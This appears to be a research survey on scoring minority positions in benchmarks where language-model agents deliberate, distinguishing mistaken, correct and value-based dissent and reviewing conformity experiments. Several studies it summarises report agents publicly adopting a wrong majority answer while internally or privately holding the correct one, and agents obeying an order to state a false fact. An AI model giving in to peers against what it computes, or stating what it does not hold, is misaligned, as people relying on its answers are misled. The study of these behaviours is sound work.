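# Telling factual error from value dissent when scoring minority views in AI deliberation

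## Three reasons a position can be in the minority

In a deliberation benchmark, several AI agents discuss each item in a test set, and a scorer measures how their positions, or the group's joint output, changed. The agents are usually instances of a large language model, each with its own instructions and sometimes its own information. Items range from logic puzzles with a known solution to disputes over public policy. Some benchmarks track what happens to minority views, out of concern that the agents will converge on one position and lose what the minority could have contributed.

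A position can be in the minority because its holder weighs values differently from everyone else, is wrong about a fact, or is the only one who is right. A benchmark that gives credit for every surviving minority view therefore rewards even those that survive only because nobody corrected a mistake.

### What the scorer records

In the simplest design, each agent answers alone, exchanges messages with the others over one or more rounds, and then answers again. The prompts in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) follow this design, with each agent giving a vote and a rationale both before and after the discussion. A scorer can then compare the two votes, but a scorer that only counts votes doesn't use the rationales.

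Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, built a more elaborate version. They break the background of an issue into short, checkable statements of fact. Each agent gets some of these facts and a starting stance of yes or no, and the agents then talk for three rounds. In some runs every agent reads every other agent's messages, and in others messages travel along a chain or a branching tree. After each round, a language model extracts the facts and stance from what each agent wrote.

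Two kinds of score come out of this. For facts, Wan and colleagues measure the overlap between what the agents started with and what still appears in their messages. With GPT-4.1 agents who could all read one another, the group's retention of important facts on news items fell from 1.00 to 0.32 in three rounds. For stances, they compute the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,\log p(\theta),$$

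where $p(\theta)$ is the proportion of agents taking stance $\theta$. Entropy is highest when the agents split evenly and zero when they all agree. Wan and colleagues treat a fall in entropy as a failure of deliberation. That is a defensible choice for their items, since they picked Reddit disputes on which human annotators had reached no consensus, and news topics on which they expected real disagreement. It becomes harder to defend when part of the disagreement comes from a mistake.

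### Three dissenters with the same answer

Take the item "Should measles vaccination be required for school entry?" and suppose that ten agents answer it. Seven say "require it" and three say "do not require it." An agent's overall answer of this kind is its verdict. The three dissenters share a verdict and have different grounds for it:

1. One believes that the measles vaccine causes autism, and would support the requirement otherwise.
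2. One accepts everything the majority believes about the vaccine, but holds that parents should decide on their children's medical treatment.
3. One believes that the vaccine causes autism and also holds that parents should decide.

The autism claim is a factual claim, meaning that evidence could in principle show it to be true or false. It is false. The claim about parents is an evaluative claim, a claim about what is good, right, fair or more important, which evidence alone does not settle. Epidemiologists can estimate how many infections a school requirement prevents, but that estimate does not determine how much parental authority is worth giving up. A mixed item is one whose verdict depends on at least one claim of each sort, and most policy questions are mixed. The majority's verdict is also mixed because it rests on a belief about what the vaccine does and a judgment that protecting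 schoolchildren outweighs parental choice.

The parental-choice dissenter is a value minority, meaning an agent that is in the minority because of an evaluative claim it holds. The autism dissenter is a mistaken minority, meaning an agent that is in the minority because of a false factual claim it holds. The dissenter who holds both claims belongs to both groups, which is a good reason to sort claims instead of agents.

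The whole-item survival score for a discussion is the share of minority verdicts that agents still hold, or that the group's output still represents, after deliberation. It includes verdicts regardless of the grounds for them. Here are three ways the measles discussion might go.

| What happens | Minority verdicts left | Whole-item survival score | Agents still believing the autism claim | Agents still holding the parental-choice claim |
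|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| Evidence corrects the autism belief | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |
| The parental-choice dissenter gives in to the majority | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 |

When evidence corrects the autism belief, the agent with no other reason for its position switches sides, and the agent that also values parental choice keeps its verdict for that reason alone. This is about the best outcome the discussion could have had, but it gets the same score as the discussion in which both errors survive and an agent abandons its values because it is outnumbered. It scores lower than the discussion in which nobody learned anything. A developer who tuned a system to raise this score would partly be tuning it to protect the autism claim.

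Stance entropy has the same limitation. It falls from 0.61 (with natural logarithms) for a seven-to-three split to 0.50 for eight to two, whichever dissenter changes sides. The fact scores of Wan and colleagues don't fix this, because they measure whether facts are still present in the discussion but not which of those facts an agent's stance depends on.

The whole-item score makes sense for summaries of public opinion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests AI-written summaries of this kind and includes a case study on whether they cover minority opinions on questions such as tariff policy. It identified the minority in two ways, by asking participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States and by automatic outlier detection. Both methods depend on how far an opinion is from the rest. That is reasonable for a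 summary, because a report of what people think about tariffs should include the opinions they hold, even those that rest on bad economics. But a discussion is supposed to give participants a chance to find out that they are wrong, and a score for discussions has to allow for that.

### The minority that is right

If the numbers in the measles example were reversed, eight agents would believe the autism claim and oppose the requirement because of it, while two would know the claim is false and support the requirement. Those two would be a correct minority on the factual question.

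Minority positions are correct often enough to matter. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports three-agent debates on six benchmarks. The agents split two to one on 39.1% of samples, and the lone agent was right in 25.5% of those splits, or about one sample in ten overall. Lone agents that are right also face pressure from their peers. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports that an agent's accuracy on objective tasks fell as misleading peers became more numerous or more capable, or argued at greater length.

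Survival scores are most appealing when the minority is correct, as it is here, and the whole-item score does move in the right direction: it drops to zero if the two agents abandon their verdicts. But a correct minority ought to win the argument, and the score can't register that outcome. It is 1.00 whether the two agents convince all eight of the others or convince nobody, because both minority verdicts survive either way.

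In a good discussion, a minority that differs on values should keep its position, or at least have it represented in the group's output, unless someone has given it a reason to reconsider. A mistaken minority should drop its error, and a correct minority should persuade the others. No single target for the number of remaining dissenters fits all three cases. A scorer also needs to know the disputed fact to tell a mistaken minority from a correct one, since in both cases a few agents contradict the rest about it.

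### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

In an essay written in 1941 and reprinted in *Facts and Values* (1963), the philosopher Charles L. Stevenson distinguished two kinds of disagreement. In a disagreement in belief, two people hold beliefs that cannot both be true, and neither is content to leave the other's belief alone. Doctors who dispute the cause of an illness disagree in this way. In a disagreement in attitude, two people have attitudes that cannot both be satisfied, because one favors something that the other disfavors or favors less, and again neither is content to let the matter rest. Stevenson's example is two men who plan to dine together but want different restaurants.

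Subject matter is a poor guide to the kind of disagreement. Stevenson imagines two people who dispute whether most voters will favor a proposed tax. Their dispute is about voters' attitudes, but it is a disagreement in belief, and a count of voters would settle it. Anyone labeling claims in the measles item could be misled in the same way. "Most parents want to make this decision themselves" is a factual claim, although it is about what parents want, while "Parents should make this decision" is an evaluative one.

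Most moral arguments contain both kinds of disagreement. When a union demands higher wages and the company refuses, the two sides may dispute how far the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford. The union also favors the raise, while the company opposes it. Stevenson argued that this clash of attitudes determines which beliefs are relevant and when the argument ends. Wage levels of fifty years ago are irrelevant because learning about them would change nobody's position. If the company agrees to pay, the union stops arguing about living costs, even if that dispute remains open.

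On Stevenson's account, all three measles dissenters disagree with the majority in attitude, since they oppose the requirement and the majority supports it, but their disagreements have different sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates the difference with two medical researchers. They may share the aim of curing a disease but quarrel over a treatment because they disagree about whether it works. Or they may agree about what each of two treatments would do but quarrel over which disease deserves the money. The autism dissenter is like the researchers who share an aim, the parental-choice dissenter is like those who agree on the facts, and the third dissenter disagrees with the majority about both the facts and the aim.

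On Stevenson's account, correcting a belief may change an attitude, because attitudes often depend on beliefs. A child stops wanting to touch a live coal, for example, on coming to believe that it burns. But two people could share every belief, make no logical error, overlook no evidence and still differ in attitude because of temperament, upbringing or social position. Stevenson claimed only that this was possible, and declined to say how often it happens. Whether a particular dissenter's verdict would change if they had the facts right is therefore an empirical question.

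It also means that it isn't always a loss when a value minority disappears. The parental-choice dissenter might learn how readily measles spreads through a school and conclude that other people's children have a stronger claim than it had thought. Stevenson would call this a rational change, because a statement of fact altered the attitude. He contrasted it with what he called persuasion, which works through repetition, loaded words and tone. An agent that drops its view after seven peers have each written that public health comes first has changed its mind mostly through persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a related worry raised by Richard Brandt, a colleague of Stevenson's. A man might turn against socialized medicine because supporting it would get him thrown out of his favorite club, which has no bearing on the merits of socialized medicine. Stevenson replied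 that he was describing what moves people and leaving it to others to judge what ought to move them. Benchmark designers have to make that judgment, because the number of agents on the other side may well move an agent but is no argument about parental authority.

Stevenson's wider theory, emotivism, holds that moral judgments express attitudes in addition to any beliefs they convey, and many philosophers reject it. Some of the naturalists he argued against treated moral judgments as a kind of scientific statement. If they were right, the parental-choice dissenter might be just as mistaken as the autism dissenter. This dispute matters less for scoring than it seems to, because a benchmark designer needs an answer key, and even someone who believes there is a fact about how far parental authority extends doesn't have one that people on both sides would accept.

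### Tasks with and without a demonstrable answer

Psychologists who study groups made a different distinction, between intellective and judgmental tasks. In a 1986 paper, P. R. Laughlin and A. L. Ellis defined intellective tasks as those with "a demonstrably correct answer within a verbal or mathematical conceptual system" (quoted in Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014, *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*). Judgmental tasks, at the other end of the spectrum, have no such answer.

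On an intellective task, the number of people who support an answer should not matter, and groups often behave accordingly. In a pattern called "truth wins", one member who understands the problem persuades the rest, even if no one else agreed at first. Trouche and colleagues cite the example of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about testing a conditional rule. Between 10% and 20% of people solve it alone, but in one experiment 70% to 80% solved it after discussing it in small groups. In an experiment of their own, 42 students answered short mathematical puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and then read another participant's argument. Students who had been wrong and read an argument for the right answer switched to it 45% of the time, while no student who had been right switched to the wrong answer.

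Majority rule is the usual model for judgmental tasks. According to a post on Cognition and Culture, it fits the results of many group experiments, except those on mathematical and logical problems. Majority rule is a reasonable way to decide, since a group that cannot demonstrate an answer still has to act, but losing the vote is not evidence of whether the minority was wrong.

"Truth wins" has limits even on questions with a correct answer. Laughlin and Ellis count an answer as demonstrable only if the member who has it also has enough ability, motivation and time to show it to the others. A partner's misplaced confidence can also lead a group to the wrong answer. In one study that Trouche and colleagues review, pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. The more confident partner was wrong in 12 pairs, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. In *Group decision making*,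 Collins describes a 1938 experiment by Thorndike in which groups reached the right answer 79% of the time when most members had started out right, but only 44% of the time when most had started out wrong.

Some factual claims fall toward the judgmental end of the scale, so the two distinctions don't match. The research that Trouche and colleagues place toward that end includes numerical estimates, perceptual questions and general knowledge, all of which can have correct answers but lack a proof that one member can lay out for another. The autism claim has the same problem. Its correct answer comes from studies of large numbers of children, which an agent in a chat can cite but can't rerun. A peer that doubts the studies can't check the answer itself, as it could check the arithmetic in a puzzle. So a group may fail to correct the autism dissenter, or may overrule a correct minority, even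 when the question has a correct answer.

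## Experiments in which one agent is right and the majority is wrong

When a question has an answer key, an experimenter can tell a correct minority from a mistaken one. Researchers have run many debates between language models on such questions, mostly to test whether discussion makes them more accurate. The results also indicate what a survival score would reward and why outnumbered agents give in.

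### How often the lone agent is right

In *Minority Sentinel*, three agents debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks on science, common sense, mathematics, pronouns and popular misconceptions. The agents ran on different models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), and each had its own persona, such as an auditor who resists conformity. They first answered alone. In each of two further rounds, they read one another's previous answers, answered again, and stated whether and why they had changed position. After the last round, the agents were split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of them, about one in four.

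In the other 511 splits, about three in four, the lone agent was wrong. A whole-item survival score would give all 686 lone answers the same credit, because each lasted until the debate ended, so most of the credit on these questions would go to errors.

The lone agent was right in 14.0% of splits on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, and in 47.0% on CommonsenseQA. Because the proportion varies so much with the questions, a designer can't correct a survival score with a fixed discount for error. The count also leaves out correct agents that switched to the majority's answer before the last round. Counting the splits before the debate might give a larger or smaller share of correct minorities.

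A system that could recognize the correct minorities could overturn the vote in their favor. *Minority Sentinel* measures the value of doing so as Net Gain:

$$\text{Net Gain} = \frac{CF - WF}{N}$$

Here $CF$ (correct flips) is the number of overturned votes in which the minority was right, $WF$ (wrong flips) is the number in which the system should have kept the majority's answer, and $N$ is the total number of questions, including those without a split. Each wrong flip cancels out one correct flip.

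Siding with the minority every time gives a Net Gain of (175 − 511)/1,754, or −19.16%. This calculation treats the majority as right in all 511 remaining splits. On a multiple-choice question both sides can be wrong, and overturning the vote then doesn't change the score, so the true figure may be less negative, though it would still be a loss. GPT-4o, acting as a judge that read each debate in full, overturned 70 votes correctly and 94 wrongly, for a Net Gain of −1.37%. A small statistical classifier had the best result of the three. It was trained on 22 features of the debate logs, such as how many endorsements each side received and whether the lone agent brought in new arguments. It overturned only 48 votes, 39 correctly and 9 wrongly, for a Net Gain of 1.71%.

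That is a modest result, since 136 of the 175 correct minorities remained outvoted. The researchers also tuned the classifier's threshold for overturning a vote separately on each dataset, and they caution that luck may explain part of the gain on the smaller ones. But the differences between datasets fit the idea of a demonstrable answer. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the classifier was right about all 11 votes it overturned, while on CommonsenseQA it was right about three of five. A lone agent can point to an arithmetic error, but it has less evidence to offer when several answers to a common-sense question are plausible.

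### Changes that happen without peers

An agent that changes its answer after seeing its peers disagree may be giving in to them, or it may be changing simply because it was asked again, as language models often do. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Hao and colleagues then took 1,040 questions on which the agents had disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. For each pair, the agent answered again in three separate runs, each starting from its first answer.

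| Second run | What the agent learned about its peers | Agents that changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| No peers | Nothing | 36.98% |
| Peer answers | The other agents' answers | 46.85% |
| Peer reasoning | The other agents' answers and reasoning | 50.56% |

The run without peers, or no-peer control, measures how often an agent changes its answer when no peer has prompted it to. Of the changes that make up the 46.85% in the run with peer answers, 55.1% came from pairs in which the agent also changed its answer in the control, though not always to the same new answer. Without the control, a researcher might have attributed the whole 46.85% to peer influence.

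Hao and colleagues count a response as "strict conformity" only if the agent keeps its answer in the control but switches to a peer's answer when it sees what its peers chose. This happened in 960 of the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer in the control (29.30%).

Subtracting the control rate from the rate with peer answers suggests a smaller effect, about 10 percentage points of all pairs, because opposite changes cancel. In 1,094 pairs the agent changed its answer only when it saw its peers' answers, and in 581 only when it did not. Some of these changes are probably noise, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt. On another benchmark, GPQA Diamond, identical calls disagreed in 22.4% of comparisons. Each pair had only one control run, and some agents that kept their answers in that run would have changed them in a second, so even the strict-conformity rate may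 include changes that peers did not cause.

A study also cannot use another study's control rate, because the rate varies with the prompt and the model. On GPQA Diamond, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when prompted only to answer again, and 16.7% when prompted to reconsider. On MMLU-Pro, the control rate ranged from 11.91% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.07% for Qwen3-Plus.

Debate did not make the group's majority vote more accurate than the control, in which the agents reconsidered alone. In both conditions, the vote of the five agents went from 76.22% of all 4,900 questions right to 77.35%. Compared with the control, exchanging reasoning changed 107 majority answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong, and it used 57% more tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

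### Which way the agents move

The strict conformity rate of 29.30% includes agents that were wrong and adopted the right answer. In 349 of the 960 cases that Hao and colleagues counted, the agent moved from a wrong answer to the right one. In 295 it moved from the right answer to a wrong one, and in 316 it exchanged one wrong answer for another.

Among agents that were wrong at first and kept their answer in the control, 49.2% had no peer with the correct answer, and only 11.3% faced a correct majority. Hao and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, which counted wrong agents only if they had at least one correct peer and adjusted for how many peers supported each agent's first answer. In that comparison, wrong agents adopted the right answer 8.75 percentage points more often than right agents adopted a wrong one.

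Hao and colleagues tested how much the number of correct peers matters by using the answer key to construct the answers of an agent's four peers, with 250 cases for each mix of correct and incorrect answers.

| Correct peers out of four | Accuracy of the agent that saw them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

One correct peer facing three wrong ones raised the agent's accuracy by 8.4 points, and a second correct peer raised it by a further 47.2. Adding the second correct peer also reduced the number of wrong peers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of an extra correct peer. Still, the agents' behavior was closer to what majority rule predicts than to what "truth wins" predicts, even though every question had a correct answer.

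Reading the peers' reasoning did not reliably help either. In 487 pairs, the agent kept its answer in the control and when it saw only its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer when it could also read the reasoning. It moved from wrong to right in 146 of these pairs and from right to wrong in 166. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues picked cases in which agents had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 64.4% of the time when a peer only stated it, and 87.0% of the time when the peer gave a plausible argument for it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus were harder to mislead, but they too adopted the wrong answer more often when the peer gave a plausible argument. A scorer looking for what Stevenson called rational changes can't just check that an argument came before the change, because the argument may be false.

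A correct minority can win only if members of the majority are willing to change their minds. Wu, Li and Li (2025) studied this in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* using logic puzzles in which each character is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). Teams of three or four agents worked out the roles from the characters' statements. They discussed one character at a time, and each agent could revise its answer after the discussion. Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority were right at the end more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority seldom corrected themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its teams, did so in only 3.6%.

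These percentages describe agents on the wrong side of the majority, but they are easy to misread as describing lone agents that are right. *Minority Sentinel* cites the 3.6% in that way, as a sign that agents abandon correct judgments to conform. Wu, Li and Li count lone correct agents separately. They report that agents kept a correct minority position more readily than they corrected a wrong one, which the researchers interpret as a bias toward an agent's own first answer. Reversals of a wrong majority, which a survival score can't register, were fairly rare, but they had the strongest positive association with a team's final accuracy of all the changes the researchers tracked.

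### Separate rates for harm and correction

In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) define two rates at which minority answers change to the majority's answer from one debate round to the next, excluding rounds in which the leading answers tie. The harmful conformity rate is the share of correct minority answers facing a wrong majority that change in this way. The beneficial correction rate is the share of wrong minority answers facing a correct majority that do so.

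The researchers compared five debate methods, each with three agents running on Qwen3-8B. These are their results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

| Debate method | Accuracy | Harmful conformity | Beneficial correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debate | 90.0% | 22.5% | 74.5% |
| Agents argue from diverse perspectives (DMAD) | 91.5% | 55.0% | 71.1% |
| Confidence decides which messages agents see (CortexDebate) | 91.8% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
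| Filter drops messages the model finds improbable (MAD-M²) | 90.0% | 62.5% | 79.5% |
| Trained controllers (DEAR) | 93.3% | 14.2% | 94.5% |

Standard debate and MAD-M² are equally accurate, yet correct minorities gave way to the majority almost three times as often under MAD-M². Overall accuracy can hide a difference like this because it covers every question, while the harmful rate covers only those, possibly few, on which a correct minority faced a wrong majority. Wu, Song and colleagues tested at most 400 questions per dataset and report the rates without the number of cases behind them, so some of the gaps may be less reliable than they look. The rates also lack a no-peer control, so an agent that switched to the majority's answer might have switched anyway.

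The researchers' own method, DEAR, uses two small controllers. One chooses which peers' messages each agent reads, and the other adjusts the randomness of the agent's next answer. DEAR had the lowest harmful rate and the highest beneficial rate on all four datasets tested, which suggests that a system can protect correct minorities without also protecting mistaken ones.

Hao and colleagues had less success with a simpler remedy. They predicted which agents were likely to adopt a peer's answer and intervened to make the riskiest fifth more independent. Among these agents, moves from right to wrong fell by 1.44 percentage points, but moves from wrong to right fell by 2.12 points, and accuracy did not detectably change. The prediction used only information available before the debate, such as each agent's confidence, and that information did little to distinguish agents about to make a mistake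 from agents about to correct one. The DEAR controllers, by contrast, were trained with rewards for correct final answers. This is probably not the only reason the results differ, but Hao and colleagues conclude that a remedy of this sort needs some signal of which answers are correct.

### Giving in without being persuaded

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) directly tests lone agents that are right. Its questions take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, and nobody in the conversation mentions the intermediate fact (here, Spain). An agent first answered correctly on its own, then saw three scripted peers assert the same wrong answer. Agents gave in on 8% of questions when running on Qwen3.5-4B, 25% on Gemma-4-E4B, 39% on Qwen3.6-27B, and 90% on Llama-3.1-8B.

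Ni and Zou also examined the models' internal activity at the moment when the agent began its second answer. They used the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates from this activity which words a model is ready to produce. They measured how often the intermediate fact ranked among the top 100 candidates and subtracted how often an unrelated place or institution did. Among agents that had given in to the majority, the difference was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 for Gemma, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.03 for Llama. So at least some agents were still computing a step toward their original answer while stating the majority's.

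Ni and Zou point out that this does not prove the agents still believed it. A reading near zero does not prove that the peers persuaded the agent either. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a wrong intermediate fact regardless of what they believed, nearly all complied, and the reading for the true fact fell to 0.04 or less in three of the four models.

When Ni and Zou hid the agent's own first answer from it, Qwen3.5-4B conformed on 89% of questions, up from 8%, while Llama conformed on 71%, down from 90%. Conformity rates in a deliberation benchmark can therefore depend heavily on whether an agent can see its first answer.

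It is also possible to ask an agent for its answer twice, once in front of its peers and once in private. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, did this to test a mathematical model of how a wrong majority forms. In the model, each agent has a private answer and a public one, and either can be right or wrong. When an agent's private answer conflicts with the majority it sees, one of two things happens:

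- With probability $c$, the agent withholds its dissent and states the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer privately with probability $a$.
- Otherwise, the agent states its own answer. It may also reconsider, with a probability that rises with the share of peers who disagree and reaches $\rho$ when all of them do. If it reconsiders, it arrives at the right answer with probability $r$.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025), which introduced the BenchForm benchmark for conformity in groups of language models, supports two of these behaviors. Mansuri and colleagues cite it both for agents that privately disagree while publicly siding with the majority and for agents that come to hold the answer they stated.

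Suppose that almost everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. A correct agent drops out of the minority if it withholds its answer and then adopts the majority's, which happens with probability $ca$. If it speaks up instead, its dissent leads some wrong agents to reconsider and find the right answer, a gain of $\rho r$, but the agent may also talk itself out of the right answer, a loss of $\rho(1-r)$. The net gain from speaking up is $\gamma = \rho(2r-1)$. From one round to the next, the size of the correct minority is multiplied by

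$$\Lambda = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma.$$

The minority grows if $\Lambda$ is greater than 1, and this is the case when $c$ is below a critical rate:

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

For example, with $a = 0.5$, $\rho = 1$ and $r = 0.8$, the critical rate is about 0.55, so a correct minority can spread if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time. If reconsidering leads to the right answer only 60% of the time, the critical rate drops to about 0.29.

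Mansuri and colleagues estimated these quantities for nine language models on hidden-profile tasks, in which agents can find the right answer only by pooling clues that each holds privately. Discussion helped less the further a team's withholding rate exceeded its critical rate, as the model predicts. Forcing agents to state the majority's answer every time nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion. Forcing them always to speak up had less effect, and increased the benefit for only one of the four language models tested. Language models that reason at length before answering withheld less but were quick to adopt the majority's answer privately, and discussion helped them more with the reasoning switched off.

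The agents in these tasks could post only a recommendation and at most one clue at a time, so the results may not hold for open argument. Mansuri and colleagues also do not claim that a private answer is what a model believes. But the difference between public and private answers matters for survival scores, because an agent that concedes in public and keeps its private answer has given up its public verdict without being convinced by its peers.

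### Using these methods on value items

Several of these methods work without an answer key. A benchmark designer could run a no-peer control on the dissenter who thinks parents should decide about measles vaccination, and ask for its verdict both privately and publicly. The designer could also count agents that move from "do not require it" to "require it" separately from those that move the other way. If agents moved toward the majority much more often than in the control, and seldom moved away from it, that would be evidence that exposure to the majority had changed their verdicts.

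The percentages can't be applied to value judgments. Hao and colleagues limit their conclusions to multiple-choice questions with a verifiable answer, and their data don't show how often agents revise a value judgment when asked again. Agents do abandon their stances on contested issues, but without that baseline, a researcher can't attribute the changes to peer influence.

Value disagreements also lack the answer key that these experiments rely on. Net Gain, harmful conformity, beneficial correction and the probability $r$ in the model of withheld dissent all depend on knowing which answer is right. If the parental-choice dissenter joins the majority, none of these measures can classify the change as harm or as correction. A designer could not train controllers like those in DEAR on such items without first deciding which verdict to reward. Wu, Li and Li acknowledge a similar limit and say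 that debates on subjective matters may need different measures of success.

A mixed item has an answer key for only some of its claims. In the measles item, a scorer could compute the harmful and beneficial rates for the agents' answers about whether the vaccine causes autism, but not for their views on parental authority or for their verdicts.

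## Experiments on issues without an agreed answer

The question of whether a city should control rents has no agreed answer, so a consensus among AI agents on it is hard to interpret. The agents may have found the best policy, or the minority may have given in. Even on questions with a correct answer, groups tend to settle on the view most members started with. In the debates of *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), when groups of three began split two to one and ended unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73–83% of cases.

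### Success without an answer key

Researchers who run discussions on contested issues often treat convergence as a possible failure, for reasons that depend on the discussion's purpose. Language models that stand in for a group of people should agree about as often as people do, but they agreed more often in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026). Agents that all choose the same option regardless of their values don't help a policy analyst who wants to know where different values lead. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues on moral grounds that real conflicts of value deserve to stay visible in a deliberation.

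None of this makes disagreement good in itself. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, uses a measure that rewards neither agreement nor disagreement about conclusions. Political scientists developed this measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, for citizens' assemblies. Each participant rates a set of statements about the issue, typically 20 to 40, and ranks a few policies. The index compares every pair of participants:

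$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{i<j}\left|\rho(C_i,C_j)-\rho(P_i,P_j)\right|$$

Here $C_i$ is participant $i$'s ratings of the statements, $P_i$ is their ranking of the policies, $\rho$ is the rank correlation between two participants, and $n_p$ is the number of pairs. The index is 1 when every pair agrees about the policies exactly as much as it agrees about the statements. Two people can want opposite policies and still score well if they disagree about the statements to a similar degree.

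Flechtner counts it as an advantage that nobody has to decide which considerations are valid. That is reasonable for values but a drawback for facts. In the measles example, the dissenter who believes that the vaccine causes autism disagrees with the majority about both that statement and the policy. The dissenter and a majority member can therefore look perfectly consistent as a pair, and correcting the error might not raise the index at all.

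Flechtner reviews 1,980 discussions, each among five agents, on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents began with about a third of the diversity of human participants. Their views then moved further apart, whereas people's views usually move closer together during an assembly. A benchmark has little minority dissent to track when its agents start out this similar. Experimenters can avoid this by assigning agents different values or stances, or by running them on different models.

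### Different models for different values

*Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) combined different values with different models in a simulated policy discussion called the AI Council. Three agents each argue for one of three policies, criticize the other two, and reply to criticism. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and rank the policies. Each evaluator is told to judge from one value perspective, such as security, risk tolerance or pragmatism, and does not see the others' rankings.

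Sela ran 120 of these deliberations. Half were about how child welfare services should balance keeping families together against child safety, and half were about what cities should do about unaffordable housing. For each topic, every agent ran on the same small language model in 25 deliberations, while in the other 35 each evaluator ran on a different one. Sela measured agreement by first-choice concentration:

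$$\text{FCC} = \frac{v_{\max} - N/K}{N - N/K}$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the number of first-choice votes for the most popular policy, $N$ is the number of evaluators (seven) and $K$ the number of policies (three). The result is 100% if all seven evaluators choose the same policy, and 14.3% for the most even split possible, three votes to two to two. (The formula printed in the paper rounds $N/K$ down, but the values that Sela lists follow from the version without rounding.)

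| Setup | Child welfare | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all agents | 70.9% | 46.0% |
| A different model for each evaluator | 46.1% | 22.9% |
| Different models, with votes weighted by how well the reasoning fits the assigned values | 40.8% | 26.6% |

Using different models reduced the average number of votes for the most popular policy from 5.6 to 4.5 on child welfare, and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing. It also changed which housing policy won most often. With one model, public housing won 23 of 25 deliberations. With different models, rent control won 15 of 35, public housing won 12, deregulation won 3, and 5 were tied.

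Lower concentration doesn't show that the evaluators represented their values better. Three of the seven were assigned the same perspective, security, so one might expect them to agree. But in the child welfare deliberations, the one running on Gemma2-9B consistently voted for established methods, while the one running on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B often drifted into arguments about performance. Sela takes this as further evidence that different models produce different behavior. However, a model that strays from its instructions also adds diversity, and it may cast a minority vote that doesn't represent its assigned value.

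Sela addresses this problem by checking the evaluators' reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 read each evaluator's reasoning together with the name and definition of its assigned value, and scored how well the reasoning fit the value from 0 to 1. It did not see the debate or the other evaluators' reasoning. Sela then multiplied the points each evaluator gave the policies by this score. A second judge, GPT-5.2, rescored a sample, and its scores correlated with Claude's at 0.74 for child welfare and 0.88 for housing.

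On child welfare, the weighting reduced concentration because several evaluators that sided with the majority had low scores. On housing, it increased concentration because the two highest-scoring perspectives, performance and risk tolerance, both usually favored deregulation. Deregulation therefore gained weight at the expense of evaluators that were spread across the other two policies. The weighted winner differed from the unweighted winner in 19 of the 35 housing deliberations.

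Sela tested only for a fall in concentration, so the rise on housing is less certain than the fall on child welfare. The two goals still conflict, because giving faithful evaluators more weight reduces diversity whenever those evaluators agree. The scores may also reflect model quality, since most perspectives ran on only one model. Sela recommends reporting the weighted and unweighted results side by side.

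The check also does not test whether an evaluator's factual premises are true. An agent told to put child safety first might oppose a vaccine requirement on the false premise that the measles vaccine causes autism. Its reasoning would fit its assigned value, so it could still receive a high score and extra weight.

In earlier designs, Sela let the evaluators reconsider their rankings. Evaluators that read summaries of one another's critiques switched to whichever policy nobody had criticized, often one that none of them had supported before. When evaluators instead reread their own reasoning and checked it against their assigned values, none changed its vote in ten test runs. This second setup resembles a no-peer control, but its result is far from the 37% that Hao and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions, with different models and prompts.

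### Blame in everyday dilemmas

The evaluators in the AI Council never respond to one another. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, studied models that do. They used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault, choosing those on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The models had up to four rounds to agree. Because they all read the same post, their disagreements probably come more from their values, or from how they interpret people's behavior, than from different information.

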